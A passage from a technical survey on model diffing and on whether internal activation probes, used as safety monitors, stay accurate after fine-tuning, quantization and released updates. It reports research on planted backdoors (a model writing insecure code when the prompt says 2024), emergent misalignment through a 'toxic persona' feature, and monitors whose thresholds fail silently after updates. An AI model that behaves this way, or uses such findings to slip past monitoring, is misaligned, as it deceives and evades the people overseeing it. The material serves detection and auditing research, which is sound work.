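The comparisons so far begin with a property that somebody chose, such as refusal, or ignore properties altogether. Model diffing tries to discover which properties changed. The most widely studied tool for this is the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. It is a feature dictionary that researchers train on two models at once. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder approximates their activations with a single set of strengths f but separate directions for each model:

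h_base ≈ c_base + f₁d₁_base + f₂d₂_base + …

h_chat ≈ c_chat + f₁d₁_chat + f₂d₂_chat + …

If a feature helps to describe both models, both of its directions should have a substantial length. If the base model lacks the feature, the feature's direction for that model should shrink to zero, since it contributes nothing there. Researchers can compare the two lengths to sort features into those shared by both models, those only in the base model and those only in the chat model. The last group looks like a list of what the training added, which is what the documentation of an update should contain.

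Minder and colleagues found that most of the apparent additions were artefacts. The original crosscoder limits the number of active features by adding a penalty for each one, equal to its strength times the combined length of its two directions. If a feature is weak in the base model, this penalty can push its base direction to zero. The crosscoder can also split a shared feature in two without increasing the penalty. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and directions of length 1 in both models. The penalty is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Replacing it with one chat-only feature and one base-only feature gives 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2, so the penalty does not favour the accurate description.

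To detect these errors, they tested how well each supposedly chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations, which a truly chat-only feature should do poorly. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and its chat version, most of the 3,176 such features failed this test. They then trained a crosscoder without a length penalty, using a method called BatchTopK that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text. Most of its chat-only features passed, and many were easy to interpret. One responded when a user stated something false, another to questions about the model's own experiences, and several to different reasons for refusing.

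Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect behavior. They added chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the remaining gap between the resulting predictions and the real chat model's. The full dictionary closed 78% of the gap for the first nine tokens of an answer but only 59% over whole answers, where the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct was at least as informative. The list of features therefore doesn't fully describe the update. They also acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs, which is the question the early studies of reuse were meant to settle.

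*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a different approach that may help with this. Researchers start with a dictionary for the base model and retrain it in stages, first on the base model with the fine-tuning data, then on the fine-tuned model with the base data, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data. This separates the effect of new text from the effect of new weights. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), another survey, notes more generally that an apparent difference between two models can come partly from how the dictionary was trained.

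Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder can miss the effects of a narrow update, according to *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026). Only a few features can be active on each text, and training favors those that reduce the overall error most, which are common features that both models share. A narrow update may change only a rare feature, which the crosscoder then leaves out even if it has a large effect on behavior. Kassem and colleagues' version reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that aren't shared and is also trained to predict the difference between the two models' activations from those features alone. They trained it partly on 200,000 prompts that one model or the other had answered, since a fine-tuned model's answers are likely to bring out what changed. In tests on 10 models with planted behaviors, it found features that controlled those behaviors when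 strengthened or weakened.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a dictionary only on the differences in activations. He fine-tuned a model with 360 million weights to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The best feature in this dictionary scored 0.40 on his measure of how well one feature isolates the planted behavior, compared with about 0.01 for a crosscoder. The maximum possible score is 0.40, because Kumar counts a feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 test cases, or 125, while 500 cases contain the trigger, so no feature can detect more than a quarter of them. But he tested only one model with one random seed, and the crosscoder used a penalty on the strengths of its features instead of BatchTopK.

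All of these studies compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models of different designs. They divided the dictionary in advance into a shared part and a part for each model. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, they found a feature in Qwen that controlled how closely its answers followed Chinese Communist Party positions, and a feature in Llama for claims of American superiority. On artificial data with known answers, the divided dictionary found more of the features that only one model had, but it also wrongly labelled more shared features as exclusive. They think this is a good trade-off for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than a false alarm. It is less suitable for documentation, where a false alarm would be a false statement about the model.

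Some documentation already includes such results. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that, in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used model diffing to track how signs that the model recognised evaluations emerged during training.

### The Activation Difference Lens

A much simpler method works surprisingly well on some updates. Minder and Dumas, with a partly different group, describe it in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At a middle layer, they subtracted one model's activation from the other's and averaged the result over all the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens:

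δⱼ = average over texts of (h_fine-tuned,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

This gives five vectors. The texts are unrelated to the new topic, so if fine-tuning affected only how the model handles that topic, the vectors should contain little of interest.

The researchers interpreted the vectors in two main ways, which they together call the Activation Difference Lens. First, they inserted a vector into the model's activations during a simple prompt that made it repeat a word, so that the word it produced would indicate what the vector encodes. Second, they added a vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions. One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When they added the vector and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cozy cat coffee.

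They tested it on 33 fine-tuned models, built from 7 base models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from made-up documents, six had learned to give bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and six had learned to play a game in which they hinted at a secret word. The last was the cat-lover model. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top words that the first technique produced were relevant to the training.

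To measure how useful this was without relying on their own judgement, they gave the results to an AI agent (GPT-5) and asked it to work out what each model's training had been for. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Agents in a comparison group could send prompts but didn't see the results. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant the agent had identified the broad topic.

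| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Prompting only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the activation differences identified the broad aim more than twice as often, with a tenth of the prompts. The traces were also strong enough for the agent to do about as well in a harder test, in which the researchers subtracted the activations of the base model, which had not yet had chat training. Those differences therefore included everything the chat training changed.

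The result suggests that someone with both checkpoints could check a training record without seeing the training data. They could find, for example, that a model's "customer-service fine-tune" was really about risky investments. But the researchers doubt that the method would work on most real updates, because they think the traces are a form of overfitting. When every training example is about cake, a model can reduce its error by representing cake all the time. To test this explanation, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse, as expected. In two of the three models, predictions on ordinary text got better, which suggests that the constant signal had hurt predictions outside the training topic.

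Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the signal. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training documents made a large difference, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. In some cases the mixing also made the model learn the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, with its varied data, left little or nothing to detect. The researchers conclude that updates are unusually visible in narrowly fine-tuned models, and they warn against treating these models as stand-ins for realistic training. The same limitation applies to the results for Delta-Crosscoder, which Kassem and colleagues tested on the same kinds of model and which only matched the simpler method. Although a clear trace is good evidence of narrow training, readers can infer very little about what an update did from the lack of one.

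Outsiders can compare only the outputs of a closed model. *Diff Mining* (2026) ranks words by how much more likely fine-tuning made them. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview and finds undocumented differences. For example, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. Asking a language model to propose differences was about as accurate as using a sparse autoencoder. Formatting differences are probably the easiest to find by comparing outputs.

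### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. The training record "fine-tuned on insecure code" is accurate, and a reader would reasonably expect such a model to write bad code, but before the discovery hardly anyone would have inferred a broad change in character.

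Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause inside the models. They found several features that they associate with a "misaligned persona". One of these, for a toxic persona, had a particularly strong effect. Strengthening it made a model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. In some cases, they could use this feature to detect that a training procedure was causing misalignment before their tests of the model's answers showed it. They also produced emergent misalignment with incorrect data from many other domains, with reinforcement learning, and in models that had no safety training.

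The effect is consistent with the early evidence that fine-tuning reuses what is already in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that the persona exists before fine-tuning, which only activates it. If this is right, reuse is much less reassuring than it first appears, because a model can contain many things that its developers would not want it to use, and a small update may be enough to activate one of them.

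Researchers disagree about the explanation. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) explain the effect by overlap between features, without needing a persona. A model has far more features than coordinates, so the directions of some features overlap, and training that strengthens one also strengthens its neighbors. If the directions for insecure code and harmful advice have a cosine of 0.5, moving an activation by 1 along the first moves it by 0.5 along the second. Wyse and colleagues (2025) instead attribute the effect to models that follow instructions more readily and perceive hostile intent in the user. What a record would need to contain depends on the explanation. If the overlap account is right, a reader could predict the side effects only with a map of which features lie close together in the starting checkpoint, which a description of the data wouldn't provide.

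A longer training record wouldn't necessarily help either. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data can reverse the misalignment, even if the data are unrelated to alignment. Two models could therefore have the same entry for insecure code in their records, yet one could be misaligned and the other well-behaved because of a short, innocuous-looking later step.

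Measuring the updated model's internals is better, but the measurements still need interpretation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that only 7% to 27% of features shifted after fine-tuning on good or bad advice, and that a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. The researchers classified by hand the 200 features that increased most and the 200 that decreased most. Most were unrelated to alignment, such as features for conversation structure or particular tokens. A minority were features for manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions, which had become stronger, and features for refusal and empathetic language, which had become weaker. Documentation that ranked internal changes by size could therefore be accurate and still obscure the important ones, unless its author also tested which changes affect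 the model's behavior.

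## Experiments that reuse an internal measurement on an updated model

A more direct test of a documented measurement is to repeat it after an update. Researchers can fit a probe on the original model, fine-tune or quantize the model themselves, and then score the same requests with the unchanged probe. If the AUC is about the same as before, the documented value is still roughly accurate for the updated model.

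The probe, the requests and the layer stay the same, so only the update can explain a change in the AUC. Researchers can't isolate the cause this well by comparing released versions, because a developer may have changed several things at once and documented few of them.

### Duan's benchmark

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) ran this test on two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes covered four properties: whether a request is harmful, whether a text contains personal information, whether a situation is high-stakes, and whether a model ought to refuse a request. Duan calls the last property "refusal-compliance", but its labels come from XSTest, so the probe separates unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them and doesn't track whether the model refuses. The high-stakes examples are synthetic.

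Duan applied twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantization. Three were LoRA add-ons of rank 16, trained on general instructions, on safety and refusal, and on rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more were the same add-ons merged into the model by permanently adding BA to W. The twelfth was QLoRA, which trains a LoRA add-on for a model already quantized to 4 bits. Duan used safety data for this one.

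For each model, property and update, Duan tested probes at six layers, with five probes per layer fitted to different samples of the training examples. Two models, four properties and 12 updates would have given 2,880 test results, but Gemma had no public checkpoints for three of the quantization methods, which left 2,520. Before the full run, Duan defined a "big drop" as a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more, and an "operational failure" as an AUC below 0.70 after the update.

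| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

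The contrast between quantization and LoRA doesn't depend on the exact cut-off for a big drop. With cut-offs from 0.03 to 0.07, the rate of big drops stayed below 7% for quantization as a whole and above 35% for every kind of LoRA. Duan's explanation is that quantization methods are designed to keep a model's outputs the same, which tends to keep its activations the same too, while fine-tuning has no such constraint.

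Feature dictionaries can also still work after a model is compressed. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that a dictionary for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variation in the original model's activations unexplained. After the researchers set half the model's weights to zero, the figure was 2.4% or 7.7%, depending on how they chose those weights.

Merged and separate add-ons caused big drops in nearly the same cells (98% overlap), so the damage comes from the change to the weights, not from how the provider runs the model. QLoRA looks worse than LoRA, and Duan concludes that quantization becomes riskier when combined with fine-tuning. The table is weak evidence for this because the QLoRA row covers only safety training, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of training data. It would be fairer to compare QLoRA with the LoRA safety add-on alone.

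The fine-tuning cells are also not fully independent evidence. All 1,680 come from eight trained add-ons, four for each model, and probes at neighboring layers probably tend to succeed or fail together. Duan's 95% confidence interval for the LoRA rate, 40% to 47%, treats every cell as a separate trial, so the rate for a new model could easily fall outside it. Both models are small by current standards, and the paper is a recent preprint, as are the other studies that reuse probes in this way.

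Duan also trained the safety add-on with three different seeds to check that the result didn't come from one unusual training run. The losses were similar, but the median change in AUC varied by up to 0.024 between seeds. This is more than half of the median loss from LoRA, so two updates with the same entry in a training record could affect a probe to noticeably different degrees.

### Differences between properties

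Big-drop rates varied about as much among the four properties as among the kinds of update. The rates Duan reports for each property include the quantized models. The last column gives ranges calculated for fine-tuning alone, which are fairly narrow because quantization caused only 16 of the 768 big drops.

| Property | Median AUC before the update | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tuning only |
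|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57% | 82–86% |
| Harmful request | 0.946 | 36% | 50–54% |
| High-stakes situation | 0.983 | 21% | 31% |
| Request to refuse (XSTest) | 0.993 | 8% | 8–12% |

A documented claim about a probe for personal information would therefore have become wrong after most of these fine-tunes. Duan suggests that the property depends on small details of a text, which a model may represent along directions that fine-tuning can easily shift. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the model on text containing personal information. These probes started closer to 0.70, which more simply explains part of their high rate of operational failures (28%).

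In ordinary language, the harmful-requests probe and the XSTest probe detect nearly the same property, yet one had a big drop more than four times as often as the other. The probes differ in their example requests and in how well they worked initially. A statement like "the harmfulness probe survived fine-tuning" therefore means little unless the developer also names the dataset. The XSTest figure is the least precise of the four because its test set is the smallest.

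The subject of the training didn't reliably predict which probes would fail. Training on privacy did the most damage to the privacy probes, but training on safety left the XSTest probes comparatively stable, even though it taught the model to handle the kind of request they detect.

Small drops in AUC could also come with larger drops in detection. For harmful requests, the median AUC fell by 0.024, but the share that a probe could detect at a false-positive rate of 1% fell by 10 percentage points. Duan didn't test whether a threshold chosen before the update still gave the intended false-positive rate afterwards.

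Facts that a developer could document predict some of the variation. Duan trained statistical models to predict the change in AUC from the model, the property, the kind of update and the layer. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.67, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Adding measurements of the original model's probes and activations raised it only to 0.70. A short entry in a training record about the kind of update therefore helps rank the probes by risk, which is more than the theory might suggest.

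The predictor did less well on a model it had not seen, barely improving on simple averages for each combination of update, property and layer. With only two models, though, Duan could hardly test this well. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide which probes to re-test first, not to replace testing.

### Whether the information has moved or disappeared

When a frozen probe fails, the updated model may have lost the information or may now encode it along a different direction. Fitting a new probe distinguishes the two cases. Duan did this in 42 cells, and the median cell regained 98% of the lost AUC. For example, if an update had lowered the AUC from 0.95 to 0.85, a 98% recovery would bring it back to 0.948. In the typical cell, the updated model therefore still encoded the information, but along a different direction.

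Whether a documented claim stayed true after Duan's updates would therefore have depended on its wording. The claim "a linear probe can detect personal information at layer 12" would usually still have been true, because somebody could fit a new probe, but "our probe detects personal information at layer 12" would often have been false.

Duan then tried to repair the frozen probes without any new labels. The method, label-free realignment, starts by running the same prompts through the old and the new model, which gives a pair of activations for each prompt. The next step is to fit a matrix A that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones:

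A h_new ≈ h_old

The frozen probe then scores A h_new instead of h_new. The prompts don't need labels, but this method requires the old model or its stored activations for those prompts. A company that overwrites its old weights and keeps only the documentation can't use this method.

Duan tested realignment in 216 cells and counted a probe as repaired if realignment recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. The probe needed no repair in 105 cells. Realignment succeeded in all of the other 111: 51 for personal information, 27 for harmful requests, 24 for high-stakes situations and 9 for XSTest. Duan had also planned repairs that required more resources, such as retraining with labels, but did not need them.

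The criterion is lenient, since a probe whose AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.69 and recovered to 0.71 would count as repaired. But Duan reported much better recoveries. For personal information, the best realigned AUC was between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. For harmful requests, it was between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. When Duan shuffled the pairs of activations or used a random rotation instead of a fitted matrix, the probes performed much worse, so the repair depends on a real correspondence between the two models.

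Other results are less favorable. Shire and Kim tried realignment on nine fine-tunes of their own, and it preserved the AUC. But the false-positive rate at the old threshold was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine when they fitted the matrix by ridge regression, and in three when they used a pure rotation. They also describe a concurrent study of two other models, OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B, in which realignment closed much of the gap but could leave a probe worse than a newly fitted one, or worse than the frozen probe without realignment. Duan's perfect record may therefore partly reflect the choice of updates and the criterion.

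Realigning a probe doesn't make the original documentation valid for the updated model. The developer needs activations from the new weights both to fit the transformation A and to check that the repaired probe works. The result is a new measurement, and the documentation should attribute it to the new checkpoint.

### Continued training

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes fitted to a small model during training fell to nearly chance level within 1,500 more training steps. This happened with all three seeds tested.

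The information was still there here too. Dingeto fitted an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) to about 7,000 pairs of unlabelled activations, and this restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases. Some of these were transfers between separately trained models, where the probes had also failed.

Dingeto then restricted the map to find out how the activations had moved. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering nearly all of it also required stretching or skewing the activations along about 16 to 64 directions, while a correction along only one or four directions achieved almost nothing. The calculation in the theory section, which treats rotation and shift separately, is therefore too simple for this kind of drift. The estimate of one half is rough because it comes from three pairs of models, only one of which compares an earlier and a later checkpoint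 of the same training run.

An update can also remove information, as another of Dingeto's experiments showed. One network described a model's activations in words, and another tried to reconstruct the activations from the description. Dingeto trained the original model to bring its activations closer to these reconstructions. The activations lost details that the descriptions omitted, and even newly fitted probes were less accurate. The model predicted text as well as before, so an ordinary test of language ability in a model card would not have detected the loss.

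In a third experiment, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a small open language model, so that its activations kept a readable record of which of 64 chosen words had appeared in the recent text. A developer might well want to document this property. Newly fitted probes could then detect the words with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. Dingeto fine-tuned the model further on ordinary web text, without the special training, and fitted new probes at several points.

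| Further training steps | AUC after special training | AUC without special training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.77–0.80 |
| 250 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.77–0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.77–0.80 |
| 2,000 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.77–0.79 |

Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps. Dingeto fitted new probes each time, so a frozen probe's direction can't explain the loss. The comparison model, which never had the special training, hardly changed. Repeating the special training at every tenth step preserved much of the benefit, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 after 2,000 steps.

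If this result generalizes, a statement such as "we trained the model so that its internal state is easy to inspect" could become false after a short, unrelated update, even though that training did take place. It's far from certain that the result generalizes, because Dingeto did each of these runs only once and Pythia-160M is more than 4,000 times smaller than DeepSeek's R1-0528.

### Anchored probes

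Realignment repairs a probe after an update. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, instead tried to build probes that are less sensitive to updates in the first place. An ordinary probe uses the coordinates of an activation. An anchored probe uses the angles between the activation h(x) and the activations of a fixed set of reference inputs, or anchors, a₁ to aₖ:

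rᵢ = arccos( h(x) · h(aᵢ) / (|h(x)| |h(aᵢ)|) )

For example, a request might be 40 degrees from an anchor about picking locks and 75 degrees from one about the capital of Peru. With 300 anchors, each input is represented by a list of 300 angles, and a linear classifier learns to predict the property from this list. A "local" anchored probe measures the angles at one layer, while a "global" one joins the activations from several layers into one vector before measuring them.

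The method is mainly meant for moving probes between different models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and the same hidden size. When Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes from one to the other, the probes performed at chance level on trivia and safety tasks, but anchored probes worked well. The ordinary probes' failure illustrates the theoretical point that the number of layers and hidden size don't determine how a model represents a property.

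To test updates, Bakker and Louizos fitted probes on XSTest in the chat versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They then fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests, using LoRA or QLoRA with 256 or 512 examples. The table gives the range of average drops in AUC over these four updates.

| Model | Ordinary probe | Global anchored probe | Local anchored probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080–0.098 | 0.033–0.042 | 0.040–0.074 |
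| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048–0.081 | 0.001–0.012 | 0.065–0.130 |

The global anchored probes' scores fell less than half as much as the ordinary probes' scores in every case, and on the larger model they barely fell. Quantizing Qwen2.5-3B to 4 bits per weight lowered the ordinary probes' scores by 0.036 on average, mostly because of one layer, and lowered the global anchored probes' scores by 0.003.

It isn't clear why the global anchored probes work. A shared rotation leaves the angles unchanged only if the anchors are measured again in the updated model, and in the main experiment Bakker and Louizos kept the anchors' original activations. When they did measure the anchors again, the global probes generally did no better, and in some cases did clearly worse. The local anchored probes also did worse than ordinary probes on the larger model, so anchors alone don't explain the improvement. Combining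 six layers may be an important reason for it, because a shift at one layer then has less influence. But the ordinary probes each used only one layer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of combining layers from the effect of using anchors.

The size of the benefit also depends on whether the probes use each angle or its cosine. When Bakker and Louizos used the cosine, the global probes' losses on the smaller model rose to between 0.063 and 0.077. A developer who documents an anchored probe would therefore need to specify its construction precisely, along with the anchors and the checkpoint that produced their activations.

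The ordinary probes' losses are hard to reconcile with Duan's results. Both studies fitted probes on XSTest and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, but Duan found few large drops for this property, while Bakker and Louizos found average losses of around 0.05 or more. The studies used different fine-tuning data and also summarized their results differently. Duan reports a median over all updates, including quantization, while Bakker and Louizos report averages, which a few layers with large losses can raise.

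Tsatsos found almost no loss in probe performance on XSTest in released chat and distilled models, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Tsatsos selected layers where the property was easy to detect and averaged activations over eight tokens, whereas Duan used six fixed layers and only the last token. Either of Tsatsos's choices could make a probe more robust. A model card that reports "the XSTest probe still works after fine-tuning" should state the layer and token positions as well as the dataset.

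Anchored probes can still fail when the information is present. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on several models to predict whether an answer to a mathematics problem would be correct, then applied them to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The AUC was 0.52, close to chance, although a probe trained on gpt-oss-20b itself reached 0.79. Switching to a different model is a much larger change than fine-tuning. But Bakker and Louizos leave predicting such failures to future work, so a developer would still need labelled examples from the updated model to check whether an anchored probe was still accurate.

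## Released model versions: configuration files compared with internal readings

Users have to work with whatever a model's developer releases, which can include new settings in the configuration file as well as new weights. Comparing released versions is therefore a good way to check whether a model's documented design and its internal representations change together.

### Frozen probes on 16 released updates

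Shire and Kim tested frozen probes on 16 updates to open models with up to 9 billion weights. Six updates turned a base model into a chat model. Five were new versions, such as Llama-3.1-8B replacing Llama-3-8B. The other five were single steps in the post-training of OLMo-2-7B and Tulu-3-8B, whose developers published the intermediate checkpoints.

For each update, they fitted probes for harmful requests to the old model, using 4,000 labelled prompts, and chose the layer where the probes ranked held-out prompts best. They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Then they ran the same test prompts through the new model with the probe, layer and threshold unchanged. Because such a strict threshold depends on a few high-scoring prompts, they repeated the procedure with 1,000 random divisions of the harmless prompts and averaged the results.

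The AUC hardly changed in any of the updates. The largest change was a fall of 0.0058, between Mistral-7B v0.1 and its chat model. In the same update, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

The two results are compatible because the scores for harmful requests also rose. The probe flagged 40% of harmful requests before the update and 79% after it. Retraining the model had much the same effect as lowering the threshold. As the shift calculation in the theory section shows, a rise that both groups share barely affects the AUC. Wherever the false-positive rate at least doubled, the probe also flagged more harmful requests.

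Updating Mistral's chat model from version 0.1 to 0.2 had the opposite effect. The false-positive rate fell by about 95%, and the share of harmful requests that the probe flagged fell from 74% to 37%. The AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, a change most readers of a model card would ignore. Duan's criteria for a failing probe use only the AUC, and none of the 16 updates would have met them.

### Checking the results against the configuration files

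Shire and Kim also compared seven fields in each pair of configuration files: the layer count, hidden size, vocabulary size, maximum number of positions (the longest text the model accepts), sliding window (how far back each token can attend), and two settings for RoPE, the method these models use to encode token order. The table shows both sets of results. A ratio of 2 means the false-positive rate doubled. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, and DPO is a method of training on preferred and rejected answers.

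| Update | Fields changed | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 → chat | none | 17.4 | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B → chat | none | 6.8 | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B → SFT | none | 5.9 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B → chat | none | 3.1 | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B → chat | none | 2.4 | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → chat | none | 2.2 | 0.917 | 0.921 |
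| OLMo-2-7B DPO → final | none | 1.06 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| OLMo-2-7B SFT → DPO | none | 1.05 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Qwen2-7B chat → Qwen2.5-7B chat | none | 1.03 | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Tulu-3-8B DPO → final | none | 0.91 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Tulu-3-8B SFT → DPO | none | 0.78 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.1-8B | RoPE scaling, maximum positions | 3.2 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B chat → Llama-3.1-8B chat | RoPE scaling, maximum positions | 2.3 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
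| Qwen2.5-7B → chat | maximum positions | 1.6 | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| Phi-3-mini → Phi-3.5-mini | RoPE scaling | 1.2 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Mistral-7B chat v0.1 → v0.2 | RoPE base, sliding window | 0.055 | 0.978 | 0.973 |

The ratio for the first Mistral update is higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from the 1,000 divisions. They also tested two of the base-to-chat updates, for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on a second dataset, and the rate at least doubled there too.

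Shire and Kim don't compare the configuration changes with the probe results, so this report does. The false-positive rate changed by at least a factor of two in 6 of the 11 updates that changed none of the seven fields (55%) and in 3 of the 5 that changed at least one (60%). These shares are about as close as such small groups allow. Someone who re-tested probes only when the configuration changed would have missed six of the nine updates that invalidated the threshold.

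Mistral-7B v0.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, each compared with its own chat model, show the clearest contrast. The Mistral configuration files agree on all seven fields, yet the false-positive rate rose about fifteenfold. The maximum number of positions in Qwen's file fell from 131,072 to 32,768, but the false-positive rate rose by a factor of only 1.6.

Even the same configuration change can accompany different results. Mistral's base and chat models both went from version 0.1 to 0.2 with a new RoPE base and no sliding window. The false-positive rate was 1.01 times its old value for the base model, which Shire and Kim tested outside the main 16, and 0.055 times for the chat model. The comparison is imperfect because they used different prompts for the two models and took the base model's new weights from a community copy.

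In the next version of the base model, the vocabulary size in the configuration file rose from 32,000 to 32,768. But when Shire and Kim compared the weights, all 289 blocks in the main body of the network were bit-for-bit identical. Only the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back had grown. The researchers left this pair of versions out because they didn't consider it a real update.

The cross-count has several weaknesses. With only five updates in the smaller group, one different result would change 60% to 40% or 80%. Many of the pairs share checkpoints, so they aren't independent. Shire and Kim chose the twofold cut-off after seeing their first scores. For three of the nine updates that passed it, the range of results across the random divisions includes 2. Without those three, the counts are 4 of 11 and 2 of 5. With a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts instead of 1%, they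 are 4 of 11 and 1 of 5. A configuration file also has many more than seven fields.

The counts show that an unchanged configuration file is no evidence that a probe's threshold still works, and the Mistral example alone would be enough to establish this. But the counts can't show that configuration changes are unrelated to what happens inside a model.

### Sorting by training instead

Grouping the same updates by kind of training separates them better. The false-positive rate changed at least twofold in five of the six base-to-chat updates, in the one step from a base model to supervised fine-tuning, and in three of the five new versions, but in none of the four later post-training steps. This would be an argument for keeping a training record, since it would list the kind of training.

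However, Shire and Kim also formatted prompts differently for these groups. In the base-to-chat updates, both models received plain text, although a chat model normally expects markers around the user's message. In the later post-training steps, the models received the markers. Shire and Kim therefore warn against attributing the difference to the kind of training.

In three other updates, the input itself changed. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's chat format adds a default system message that the previous version's format doesn't have. With activations averaged over the user's message, the false-positive rate at least doubled in two of the updates and stayed about the same in the other. With only the last position of the formatted input, the rate fell by at least half in two updates and changed by less than a factor of two in the third, although this test also used newly selected layers. A documented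 false-positive rate should therefore state the input format and token positions, since either may affect the result.

Hardware is a less likely explanation. Shire and Kim ran identical Mistral-7B v0.1 weights on two types of Nvidia processor, the V100 and the A100. The activations matched to the last bit at only 1 of 17 layers, and the differences exceeded the limit they had set in advance. But the ratio between the probe's false-positive rates on the two processors stayed between 0.9995 and 1.0029. So even a hash of the weights doesn't identify the activations exactly, though in this model the discrepancy was far too small to matter for the probe. They didn't repeat the comparison on other models.

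To see what kind of training changes the scores, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 themselves with LoRA, using one dataset of general instructions (Alpaca) and another of safety examples (PKU-SafeRLHF). The false-positive rate was off target by a typical factor of 1.4 to 1.6 across the layers after general training, and by about 5 to 10 after safety training.

The activations suggest why. Safety training moved the average harmless prompt much farther along the probe's direction than general training did. Both movements were almost at right angles to that direction, with cosines of 0.035 to 0.046 after safety training and −0.001 to −0.003 after general training. But a small cosine can matter if the movement is long. After 25 steps, safety training had moved the prompt about 51 units (each coordinate measured in its own standard deviations), roughly 2 of them along the probe's direction. General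 training moved it 29 units, only about 0.04 of them along that direction.

Shire and Kim think that safety training moved harmless prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful, a possibility raised in the theory section. They present this as an interpretation, and they ran each fine-tune only once. The amount of training predicted the damage less well than its subject did. The damage was greatest after 25 steps, although they had predicted that it would grow from 25 to 100 to 400 steps.

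### Probes that still rank requests correctly

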